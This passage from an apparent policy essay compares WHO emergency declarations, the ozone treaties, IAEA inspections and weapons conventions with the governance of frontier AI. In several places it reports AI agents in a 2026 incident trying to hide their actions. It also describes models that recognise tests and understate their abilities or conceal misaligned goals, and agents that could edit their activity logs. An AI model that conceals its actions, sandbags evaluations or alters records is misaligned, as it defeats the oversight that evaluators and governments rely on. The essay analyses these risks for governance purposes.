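WHO acted quickly in Geneva but could not make up for the time already lost in Ituri. Its experts thought the outbreak had begun a couple of months earlier. Health workers mistook the first cases for malaria or typhoid, and the usual tests, designed for another Ebola virus, came back negative. Anderson reports that the only Congolese laboratory able to identify Bundibugyo was in Kinshasa, 1,700 kilometres away. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, complained that WHO had been "a little late". Tedros replied that detecting outbreaks was the job of countries and that WHO only supported them. He is right under the Regulations, so even an official with excellent powers to declare an emergency may be unable to use them until someone else notices the danger.

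Several governments ignored WHO's advice, issued with the declaration, that no country should close its borders or restrict travel. A US entry ban on many travellers from the region took effect the next day, and Bahrain, Jordan and Rwanda had announced bans by 25 May, according to AsiaOne's *Ebola travel restrictions 2026* (2026). National Herald's *WHO chief appeals against travel bans as Ebola cases surge* reports that Tedros asked these countries to reconsider, saying that such measures discourage transparency. In October the United States extended its measures for 30 days, even though Uganda had by then contained its outbreak, according to Sekyi's *US Extends Ebola Travel Notice for DRC, Uganda and South Sudan* (2026). US officials pointed to a traveller who had gone from the Democratic Republic of the Congo through Uganda to Kenya and died there.

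WHO's claim that travel restrictions have no basis in science is too strong as a general rule, since New Zealand kept COVID-19 out for long periods by closing its border. The claim is more convincing for Ebola, which spreads through contact with body fluids, and for regions where people can cross land borders without meeting an official.

By 17 November the Democratic Republic of the Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Axadle's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains its response* reports that the epidemic grew about twice as fast in its first six months as the West African one had. This happened even though WHO took two days to declare an emergency in 2026, compared with 138 days in 2014. That does not make early declarations useless, because the Congolese outbreak was in a war zone, with no vaccine,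 and nobody knows how large it would have become if Tedros had waited. Uganda, which had peace and a working health service, had no new cases between 16 July and the committee's second meeting in August, when members praised its rapid control of the disease, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

At that meeting the committee again advised that the epidemic was not a pandemic emergency, and Tedros agreed. Meanwhile, the new top level may have weakened the alarm below it. In May, Anderson began his report by saying that the outbreak did not pose a pandemic threat, and described WHO's alarm as its second-highest. Readers far from the region could easily have taken this as reassurance.

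### What carries over to AI

WHO's experience is good evidence that an international body can let one official declare an emergency without the agreement of its experts or of powerful states. Tedros did this against the majority of WHO's expert committee in 2022 and before receiving any advice in 2026, and the committee later agreed with him both times. WHO (2022) also made the disagreement public, stating in its report on the July 2022 meeting that the members had not reached a consensus and setting out the arguments on each side. The UN Panel's single agreed text does not set out disagreements in this way.

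An international AI body would also benefit from the right to use unofficial reports. Under rules like WHO's, an official could have asked the US government about the Hugging Face breach on 17 July 2026, the day after the company disclosed it, and expected a first reply the next day. Judging by China's reply to WHO in January 2020, the US reply might have come late or contained little.

The comparison with AI is weakest on evidence. Governments have negotiated over epidemics since 1851, and doctors broadly agree on what counts as a case of Ebola. A laboratory in another country can test the same sample, as the corrected Kinshasa result shows on a small scale. But most of the evidence about a frontier model stays with its developer. There is also no agreed definition of an AI incident, so an official could not report that incidents had doubled in a month.

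WHO also had a second chance to act because case counts kept rising. Its advisers opposed declaring an emergency, or could not agree, in June 2019, January 2020 and June 2022. Each time the outbreak visibly kept growing, and WHO declared an emergency within five weeks. Disagreements over AI agents may not be resolved this way. The agents in the 2026 incident tried to hide what they were doing, and more capable ones might succeed. The count of known incidents could then stay flat while the danger grew. An official who waited for the numbers to resolve the disagreement, as Tedros did in January 2020, might wait too long.

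## Whether a treaty can bind states before the science is settled: ozone and climate

Governments are free to ignore the advice that comes with a WHO declaration. A treaty can bind them, but they usually want to understand a danger before they sign one. The best-known exception is the treaty to protect the ozone layer. In September 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, while scientists were still arguing about what was destroying ozone over Antarctica. Five years later, most of the same governments accepted the precautionary principle in a treaty on climate change, but they found binding limits much harder to agree on.

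### What scientists knew when states signed

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs drift up to this ozone, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine that destroys it. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator on ozone, recalled in 2001 that people derided and hotly debated this theory before scientists proved it.

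| Step | What scientists knew | What they still disputed | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, March 1985 | CFCs were building up and could in theory destroy ozone | Whether the loss would ever be large | Research, shared data, and controls if harm was found likely |
| Report of the Antarctic hole, May 1985 | Spring ozone over Antarctica had fallen steeply | Whether chlorine or air movements caused it | Nothing new |
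| Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | The hole covered an area as large as the continent | Still the cause, and whether the rest of the world was at risk | A freeze on CFCs, then cuts of 20% and 50% |
| Ozone Trends Panel, March 1988 | Man-made chlorine was the main cause of the hole | How much of a smaller northern loss was due to CFCs | Nothing new until 1990 |

The Vienna Convention set no limit on any chemical. Article 2 required parties to control an activity only "should it be found" likely to do harm (Centre for International Law, *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, 1985). The negotiators did not say who would make that finding, so a state that disliked the evidence could wait. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* notes that many people were disappointed. But governments also let the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) start negotiating a protocol,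 a further treaty that could contain controls. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* notes that they did this two months before anyone published news of the ozone hole, so a forum already existed when the news came.

Three British scientists, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, reported the Antarctic losses in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (1985), when models suggested that ozone would change little for at least another decade. Those models were for 30° north, but people often accepted them as global estimates by default. Because the winds seemed unchanged, the three scientists suggested that chlorine could explain the losses and that extreme cold made Antarctica uniquely sensitive to it. Other scientists thought that air with little ozone was moving in from elsewhere. If that had been the whole explanation, cutting CFCs would not have closed the ozone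 hole.

In August 1987, 160 scientists, engineers and technicians gathered in Punta Arenas, Chile, for eight weeks of research on the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole (Zurer, *Complex Mission Set To Probe Origins of Antarctic Ozone Hole*). Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September, during the expedition. Two weeks after the signing, one scientist still described a "complex interplay" of chemistry and air movement, and NASA's team thought it premature to speculate about the rest of the world, according to the New Zealand newspaper Press (1987).

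The stronger evidence came in March 1988 from the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists convened by NASA and other agencies. They reanalysed nearly all the measurements and concluded that the weight of evidence strongly indicated that man-made chlorine was the main cause of the hole. They also found that ozone over much of the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3% since 1969, perhaps only partly because of CFCs. By May, the expedition's full results left "no doubt" about the human cause, according to Physics Today's *Ozone Depletion at the Poles* (1988).

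The Trends Panel also corrected a 1985 report by other researchers, based on satellite data, that ozone was falling by about 1% a year worldwide. The researchers had misjudged how quickly part of the instruments was wearing out. The corrected loss was 2 to 3% over seven years, and the ordinary solar cycle probably explained much of it. The negotiators at Montreal could not yet be sure which of the two alarming reports of 1985 was right and which was greatly exaggerated.

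Governments therefore agreed on the size of the cuts six months before scientists had largely settled the cause of the hole. But a treaty of this kind binds a state only after the state ratifies it, and the Protocol did not take effect until 1 January 1989. The US Senate approved it in March 1988, just before the Trends Panel reported, if the order of events in NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* is right. The main dispute was over before anyone had a legal duty to cut production. The ozone case is good evidence that states can negotiate binding terms under uncertainty, but weaker evidence that they will carry them out while the uncertainty lasts.

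### How the Protocol worked

The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, as published in the Official Journal of the European Communities (1988), required a freeze on CFCs at their 1986 level from July 1989, a 20% cut from July 1993 and a 50% cut from July 1998. Under Article 2(4), the last cut would go ahead "unless the Parties decide otherwise" by a two-thirds majority that also represented two-thirds of their consumption. The AI bodies have no default action like this one, which states that doubted the science could stop only by winning a vote. An earlier draft published by UNEP required the majority to represent only half of consumption, so the negotiators made the cut harder to cancel.

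Article 6 requires states to review the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each review. So nobody has to persuade a reluctant government that the evidence has changed enough to justify a meeting. A chronology in the World Meteorological Organization's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (1998) lists assessments in 1989, 1991 and 1994, and changes to the controls in 1990, 1992 and 1995.

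Article 2(9) lets the parties change the controls without being held up by holdouts or slow ratification. They must first try to reach consensus on an "adjustment". If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt it. It then binds every party, including those that voted against it, usually about six months after formal notice. At first, the majority also had to represent half of total consumption, which favoured the largest users. An amendment agreed in London in 1990 replaced this requirement with separate majorities of the developing countries and of the other parties. The parties seem never to have needed such a vote, though a state that expects to lose one has good reason to compromise.

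The parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment in London on 29 June 1990, and the adjustments took effect sooner. They took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The London Amendment, which covered new chemicals, needed ratification. It did not take effect until August 1992, and only 65 parties had accepted it by July 1993, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. The parties used adjustments to replace the 50% cut due in 1998 with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 to bring the phase-out date forward to 1996.

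The limits on trade with non-parties addressed free riders. Without them, a company could have moved its factory to a country outside the treaty and sold CFCs to the countries inside it. Under Article 4, parties had to ban imports of CFCs from non-parties within a year of the Protocol taking effect, and they could later extend the ban to products containing CFCs. A non-party could avoid the ban by showing that it obeyed the same limits. A party that lost a vote could withdraw after four years, but the ban would then apply to it.

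In the earlier example of two states in a race, a state that raced alone gained 2. A trade penalty of 3 would turn that into a loss of 1, so neither state would want to break an agreement that both were keeping. The penalty would not help them reach an agreement, because if both are racing, neither imposes it. Under Article 16, the Protocol would take effect only after at least 11 ratifications, from states that together made up two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. This helped the states reach an agreement because none of them had to cut first and hope that others would follow.

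Poorer countries had used few CFCs, but many expected to need far more refrigerators. The 1987 protocol gave them ten extra years to comply and a vague promise of aid, but China and India stayed out. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund, through which richer parties pay the "agreed incremental costs" of switching to other chemicals (Article 10 of the amended text, in Centre for International Law, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1987). Under Article 5, a developing country that cannot comply because the money or technology did not arrive can report this, and the other parties may not start compliance proceedings against it until they have considered the case. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

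### Why the climate treaty moved more slowly

Article 3 of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, adopted in 1992, accepts precaution in nearly the same words as the Rio Declaration. The convention sets no binding limit on any country's emissions. As with ozone, governments signed before scientists had settled the cause. Only in 1995 did the IPCC conclude that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence" on the climate, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's website.

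Governments agreed to cut ozone-depleting chemicals 30 months after the Vienna Convention. They took five and a half years after the climate convention to agree on the Kyoto Protocol, which limited only the emissions of richer countries and which the United States never ratified. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each state chooses its own target. By then, scientists were surer about the causes of global warming than they had been about the ozone hole in 1987, but better evidence had not been enough to produce binding cuts.

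One obstacle is that the parties decide by consensus. They have never adopted their draft rule on voting (draft rule 42), partly because oil-exporting states objected to majority decisions. The Convention requires them to adopt their rules by consensus, so any state that prefers consensus can block majority voting. Consensus can fall short of unanimity, as it did at Cancún in 2010, when the Mexican chair declared an agreement adopted over Bolivia's objection, but she would have found it much harder to override the United States or China.

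The Vienna Convention also requires consensus on rules of procedure. But the ozone negotiators wrote the rule for voting on controls into the Protocol itself, so each state accepted it by ratifying. If the founders of an institution leave its voting rules for later, any member that doesn't want them can veto them.

### What the IPCC's approval buys and costs

Scientists write the IPCC's main reports, but government representatives must approve each line of the summary for policymakers. The process involves 195 member states (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, 2024). The scientists can refuse wording that the underlying report does not support, so in principle delegates can change the emphasis but not the findings.

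Governments approve the IPCC's summaries, which makes it hard for their ministers to disown the findings. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, credit this approach with political buy-in and note that the assessments became the scientific basis of the Paris Agreement. They also warn that government involvement may soften the summaries. Pouget and colleagues report that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise.

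A full IPCC cycle takes five to seven years. Writing and review take up most of that time, and line-by-line approval only a small part. Even so, a text that 195 governments must accept is hard to revise quickly when something unexpected happens.

The ozone assessments are written without line-by-line government approval. Formal planning of the 1998 assessment began in January 1997, and 73 participants finished the summary at a meeting in Switzerland in June 1998. Governments decided only how to respond, yet they accepted the science, so line-by-line approval isn't always necessary for acceptance. It may be more useful when the subject already divides political parties. In Colorado Public Radio's *30 Years Ago, The Ozone Hole Wasn’t The Political Football* (2017), Sam Oltmans, a retired US government scientist, says that CFC manufacturers resisted at first but that ozone was never a political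 "litmus test" as climate change is.

As with the ozone assessments, no government has to approve the UN Panel on AI's wording. Before the Panel existed, Pouget and colleagues warned that a scientist-led UN process could dilute the content on AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. They preferred a slow UN report written with governments and a separate, faster one by independent scientists. The Panel's use of broad consensus and the US objections to its membership give their warning some support. But under an IPCC-style approval rule, the United States could have contested every line of the brief on the Hugging Face breach, and the brief would almost certainly not have appeared in September.

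### Whether the rules or the circumstances explain the ozone success

The ozone layer is healing and should recover by around mid-century, according to the United Nations (2018). A sceptic can attribute this to favourable circumstances, since a few companies made most of the CFCs, substitutes were available, the United States led, and the biggest American producer came to favour a phase-out.

The concentration of producers certainly helped, but the availability of substitutes only partly explains the treaty, because the treaty helped bring them about. In 1987, industry did not have replacements ready for many uses. Chemical companies had little reason to develop them while CFCs were cheaper, and the Protocol gave them one by creating a future market for substitutes.

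The commercial interests of leading firms also only partly explain the timing. American producers had said in 1986 that they could accept an international limit, which would at least bind their European rivals too. But in March 1988, six months after Montreal, the chairman of DuPont, the largest producer, refused a request from three US senators to stop making CFCs. The company reversed course three weeks later, after the Trends Panel had reported. Commercial interest therefore better explains why the parties could tighten the controls so quickly than why they signed.

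US leadership has more support. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978 and pressed for deep cuts in the negotiations. In Senate testimony, Benedick (2005) recalled that Ronald Reagan was the first head of state to endorse the Protocol and that the Senate voted for it unanimously.

Methyl bromide offers a rough test of how much the Protocol's rules contributed. Parties later used the same procedures for this pesticide, for which some farmers had no equally good substitute. Richer countries were supposed to stop most uses by 2005, but the United States kept obtaining exemptions for crops such as strawberries for about another decade. The rules were much less effective where giving up the chemical was expensive.

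Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) suggest the opposite. Companies replaced CFCs with these gases, which do not destroy ozone but strongly warm the climate. At Kigali in 2016, the parties added HFCs to the Protocol with a binding schedule that requires developing countries to cut them by 80 or 85% by the late 2040s. A year earlier in Paris, nearly the same governments had let each country choose its own climate targets. The comparison is imperfect because HFCs have fewer producers and better substitutes than carbon dioxide, which made them easier to regulate. Still, it suggests that rules can secure binding cuts that governments might otherwise leave voluntary, as long as the cuts are affordable.

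### How frontier AI compares

Frontier AI is at least as concentrated as CFC production was. According to the article on the OECD's website, industry produced 51 of the most notable models in 2023 and universities only 15, with the leading companies in a few regions. A treaty would therefore need to bind very few developers. But concentration helps less once a company publishes a model. A closed CFC factory makes no more gas, while anyone with enough computing power can keep running and copying a published model.

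The lack of a substitute is a bigger problem. Refrigerator makers could replace CFCs because customers wanted cold food, and another gas could keep it cold. With frontier AI, customers often pay for the same ability that causes concern, such as finding flaws in software. Nobody has an equally capable model that is known to be safe, so a cap on capability would mean giving up some of the benefit. But a company can replace a badly isolated test with a well-isolated one and still sell the model. In this respect, rules about how developers train and test models are closer to the CFC ban than limits on what models can do.

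US leadership is now largely missing. In 1988 the Senate unanimously accepted a treaty that let other countries help tighten American obligations by vote. In 2026 the White House opposed even a new forum that might drift towards governance. The earlier vote does not show that the Senate would accept such a rule for AI, because the original voting rule gave considerable weight to the largest CFC users, including the United States, and nobody thought CFCs would decide the balance of power with the Soviet Union.

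Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both asked for international rules, and their firms, like the CFC makers, may prefer a limit that also binds their competitors. But DuPont could expect to sell replacements for CFCs, while OpenAI and Anthropic would give up sales with no comparable new product to make up for them, so their support may weaken if the rules become expensive.

The ozone negotiators also gave each chemical an ozone-depleting potential, so that a tonne of halon-1301, used in fire extinguishers, counted as ten times as harmful as a tonne of CFC-11. This gave a 50% cut a clear meaning. There is no agreed unit of danger for AI models, so governments could not define a 50% cut in the total risk from them.

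Reviews would also need to be much more frequent. If the trend cited by the UN Panel held, the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete would double roughly seven to twelve times in the four years that the Protocol allows between assessments.

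## Whether inspection can settle a disputed warning

In 1987 scientists could fly instruments through the ozone hole because nobody had a reason to keep them out. With a secret weapon or a frontier AI model, the party under suspicion holds most of the evidence. When Dario Amodei asked the Security Council for ways to verify commitments on AI, he was repeating an old hope of arms control, that when states dispute the facts, an inspector both sides trust can check them and turn a contested warning into an agreed one.

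### From an anomaly to the Security Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Under these checks, called safeguards, a state declares what nuclear material it has. Inspectors measure the material, take samples and look for anything that does not match the declaration. If the state cannot explain an anomaly, the Director General can request a special inspection of places the state has not declared.

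Inspectors who conclude that a state has broken its agreement report this to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board votes on whether to make a formal finding of non-compliance, and no member has a veto. If the Board makes that finding, it must report the state to the Security Council, according to VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna. The centre counted six cases of non-compliance up to 2022. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* notes that the Board can take its steps one after another or all at once.

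No AI body has a procedure that comes as close as the IAEA's to a trigger with a default action. But the IAEA's Statute sets no deadline for the report, which weakens the default.

| Case | Finding of non-compliance | Report to the Security Council | Days between | What the Council did | Inspectors' access afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 1 April 1993 | 1 April 1993 | 0 | Called on it to comply, 40 days later | Limited; none from December 2002 to July 2007, or since April 2009 |
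| Iran, first case | 24 September 2005 | 4 February 2006 | 133 | Demanded a halt to enrichment, then imposed sanctions | Iran withdrew the extra access it had allowed voluntarily |
| Iran, second case | 12 June 2025 | 9 September 2026 | 454 | Met on 27 October 2026, without new measures | None at the bombed sites |

### North Korea and Iran

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and inspectors soon found that its declaration did not match their samples. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), the inspectors' analysis suggested undeclared plutonium. The inspectors asked to see two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. The Director General requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993. North Korea refused that too and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board voted 51 days after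 the Director General's request.

The inspectors had shown that something was wrong, but they never found out how much plutonium North Korea had made. In May 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor in a way that prevented them from reconstructing the fuel's history. It quit the IAEA the next month. In October it agreed with the United States to freeze its main plutonium plants, and inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. North Korea expelled them in December 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006, thirteen years after the Board's finding. The finding was an excellent early warning and helped bring about a worthwhile freeze, but it did not prevent the bomb.

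The first Iranian case began in 2002, when an exiled opposition group said Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. The group was easy to distrust because it had strong reasons to exaggerate. Inspectors visited a few months later and found an enrichment plant under construction, so the claim no longer depended on the group's word. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear work and imposed a series of sanctions when it did not. A 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers suspended most of the dispute and gave inspectors more access than before.

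On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, because it had failed since 2019 to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Nineteen states voted in favour, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and 11 abstained, according to Kyabram Free Press' *Big step as Iran found in breach of nuclear obligations*. Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025) reported that Iran said in response that it would build a new enrichment plant "in a secure location". The next day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States soon joined. The IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of the month.

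Israel must have planned an operation of that size well before the vote, so the finding probably did not cause the attack. But another government that saw bombs fall a day after a finding of non-compliance might well be more reluctant to let inspectors in.

Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites that autumn. In November 2025 the Board passed another resolution, and Iran cancelled an agreement on how safeguards would resume at the bombed sites (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). A second war began in February 2026. In June the Board again demanded access but stopped short of a referral (WTOP News, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*). It finally reported Iran in September, by 23 votes to 3.

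Britain, France, Germany and the United States, which proposed the referral, called it a "mandatory action" that the Board had patiently postponed for more than a year (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). The delay may have been sensible, but it also shows that governments can put off a duty that has no deadline for as long as they have the votes.

Russia and China voted against putting the report on the Security Council's agenda and lost 11 to 2 (News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026). Six weeks earlier, however, they had vetoed an extension for the experts who monitored sanctions on Iran (Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers Council action unlikely.

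Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. In its November 2026 report, the IAEA still could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

Iran's ambassador says the strikes made access "materially impossible". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) quotes another official complaining that the attackers disrupted inspections and then used the disruption as a pretext. His complaint has some merit, since the United States both bombed the sites and sponsored the resolution. But the strikes do not explain why Iran also keeps inspectors away from sites that nobody bombed. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, told the Council that the Bushehr power plant was the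 only exception.

Inspectors had less access after the referrals of 1993 and 2006 than before them. Since a referral can reduce access, the Board should want something in return. The 2006 referral led to sanctions, which probably helped bring about the 2015 agreement. The 2026 referral has so far led only to a meeting, but the Board had little access to lose, since Iran had not let inspectors into any declared facility in the preceding three months.

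North Korea and Iran are also unusual cases. Last year inspectors worked at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, and the IAEA drew conclusions about 179 states. Most of the value of inspection comes from confirming that countries have declared their uranium correctly, which reassures their neighbours but doesn't make the news.

### The warning about Iraq

In 2002 the US and British governments warned that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Security Council voted unanimously that November to give Iraq a final opportunity to disarm, and inspectors returned after almost four years away. Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat, led the search for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, while the IAEA, under Mohamed ElBaradei, looked for a nuclear programme.

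Blix's teams made more than 700 inspections. They found missiles that flew further than the Council allowed, and had dozens of them destroyed. They also found a few empty chemical warheads, but no stocks of banned weapons. On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Council that he had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. His experts had also established in only about a month that documents supposedly showing an Iraqi uranium deal with Niger were forged.

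Blix was more guarded. In January he complained that Iraq had not genuinely accepted disarmament and could not account for chemical agents it had once possessed. In March he told the Council that the remaining work would take months.

The United States, Britain and Spain wanted the Council to declare that Iraq had missed its final opportunity. They could not find nine votes, and France had promised a veto, so they withdrew their draft on 17 March. The invasion began three days later. The US-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The group did find some old shells, and it concluded that Saddam Hussein hoped to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended.

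The warning was false, the inspectors were close to showing this, and the Council was right to withhold its approval, but the war happened anyway. A body that rejects a warning cannot restrain a powerful state that has already decided to act.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government in late 2002 thought there was a 70% chance that Iraq had hidden weapons, and that each month of inspections had a 50% chance of finding them if they existed. After one month of finding nothing, the estimate falls to 54%, and after four months it is about 13%. Some US officials argued instead that finding nothing only showed how well Iraq hid things. But an empty search by itself could not raise the estimate, and would leave it at 70% only if the hiding were perfect.

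Iraq's poor cooperation was a better reason for suspicion, but it turned out to have causes other than hidden weapons, including Saddam's wish to keep Iran unsure whether he had them. In the 1980s, inspectors had visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while a secret weapons programme went on elsewhere, and they discovered its extent only after the war of 1991. That failure also gave people some reason to distrust a clean report in 2003. But the inspectors of 2003 had far wider powers, and the reports of the 1980s were little evidence of how well those powers worked.

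### Russia's complaint about Ukrainian laboratories

In October 2022 Russia became the first state to invoke Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention, which lets a state that suspects a breach take its case to the Security Council. Russia complained that Ukrainian laboratories were developing biological weapons with American help. The United States and Ukraine answered that these were public health laboratories, which a long-running US programme helped to secure.

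Russia proposed a commission of inquiry made up of all 15 Council members. On 2 November, only China joined Russia in voting for the draft. The United States, Britain and France voted against it and the other ten members abstained, so it would have failed even without a veto.

Most members evidently did not find the complaint credible enough to investigate on Russia's terms. That was reasonable, since Russia had invaded Ukraine that February and badly needed a justification, and it would have sat on the commission that judged its own accusation. But the ten abstentions did not show that the accusation was false. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and UN disarmament officials told the Council that they knew of no such weapons programme but had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate. Russia could therefore keep repeating the charge.

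The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this problem better. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of another at short notice, and the accused state may not refuse. The treaty's Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours, but only if three-quarters of its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. During the visit, the accused state may conceal equipment or papers unrelated to chemical weapons. A state that has complied with the treaty can therefore clear its name fairly quickly, which may publicly embarrass a dishonest accuser.

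No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. Governments may fear a retaliatory request against their own sites, or a search that finds nothing and makes a guilty state look innocent. The procedure seems sound as written, but nobody knows how it would work in a real dispute.

An AI body would need a way to reject a warning as well as to act on one. Without it, a government would risk little by falsely claiming that a rival's laboratory had lost control of its agents, in order to slow the laboratory down or get a look at its work. If the body could only act or stay silent, it would either punish an innocent developer or leave the suspicion in place, and after a few such episodes governments would have good reason to ignore the body. The UN Panel could write that an accusation lacked evidence, but it could not send anyone to check.

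### What outsiders can check about frontier AI

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) names the IAEA as one precedent for an organisation that would set AI safety standards and might monitor whether developers followed them. Ho and colleagues expected adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be "highly difficult", though they thought rival powers might share an interest in safe systems.

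AI is harder to inspect than nuclear material, partly for physical reasons. Nobody can copy 440 kilograms of uranium, and traces of it can remain on a wall for years, whereas an AI model is a set of files that anyone with access can copy. The records of what the model did are also files, which a company or an AI agent could edit, and OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they were doing.

Large computing sites are the closest AI equivalent to a uranium plant, because they use as much electricity as a town and satellites can photograph them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that most treaty proposals would regulate models trained with more than a set number of computing operations. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, while the treaty proposals start as low as 10²¹. Better algorithms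 let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so a fixed threshold misses more models every year, and some researchers would revise it every couple of months. Even after finding a site, an inspector would still have to learn what was running inside.

An inspector has to test a model to learn what it can do. Righetti, a researcher cited by Scholefield and colleagues, argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be harmless, because answering questions about biology is very different from helping a novice make a weapon. He therefore wants tests that resemble the real danger closely enough to persuade a policymaker. Others would require developers to provide positive evidence of safety. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

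Righetti's first point holds only if the model performs as well as it can when tested. The second *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), published in July, lists research priorities and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba. It identifies a major practical problem for safety testing: models that can tell when they are being tested may understate harmful abilities or conceal misaligned goals. American and Chinese researchers agree on this, so it is not simply an excuse for refusing inspection.

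Suppose the initial estimate is 70%, as in the Iraqi example, but the model usually recognises the test, so each round has only a 5% chance of exposing a hidden tendency. Four clean rounds would then lower the estimate only to about 66%. This overstates the drop, because a model that hid something in the first round would probably hide it the same way in the next three.

Outsiders can also count incidents. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, used an OECD database to show that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The OECD collects these from news reports, so the rise reflects more use of AI and more press attention as well as more harm. The count omits an agent's misbehavior inside a laboratory until someone discloses it.

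### Joint tests and the companies' promises

Governments have begun to practise testing together. The international network of AI institutes held its first joint exercise in November 2024, when American, British and Singaporean experts tested a model that Meta had already published. They assessed its academic knowledge, its command of several languages and its tendency to invent facts that were not in a text. A second round covered safeguards in ten languages, and a third, in July 2025, tested AI agents for data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks.

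The institutes learned mainly about method, such as how much the language of a prompt or the settings of a test could change a score. This is useful because two honest inspectors who set up a test differently may get different results, which would give governments a second dispute. But the exercises were not inspections. Nobody was accused of anything, and a published model is much easier to obtain than one a company is still training. China does not belong to the network, so it would have little reason to accept the network's verdict on a Chinese model.

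Companies offered more in September 2026. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Later that month six companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House that provides for an external auditor, the Associated Press reported.

By the end of November there seemed to be no public report from an evaluator working inside Anthropic or OpenAI under these pledges. That may only mean such arrangements take time. Their terms will matter more than how quickly they are made. A state inspected by the IAEA does not pay the agency for the visit and cannot instruct it. If a company chooses its evaluator, pays the fee and approves the text, outsiders will learn roughly what the company could have told them itself. An evaluator free to publish damaging findings without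 permission would be much more useful, even to the company, because a clean report would be believable.

### Which disputes about AI an inspector could settle

| Dispute | What an inspector would need | Could inspection settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| What happened in an incident | Activity logs, network records, interviews | Usually, if nobody has altered the records |
| Whether the company took ordinary care | Security settings, internal rules, staff | Yes, once there is an agreed standard of care |
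| What a model can do | The model itself, computing power and time | Largely for abilities it displays; less for those it may hide |
| Whether a model has concealed goals | Reliable ways to detect deception | Not yet |
| What future models will do | Evidence that does not exist yet | No |

The 2026 incident belongs in the first row, since investigators established the main facts within six weeks. It helped that the victim was a separate company with its own records. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's systems, an inspector would have depended on OpenAI to learn of the incident.

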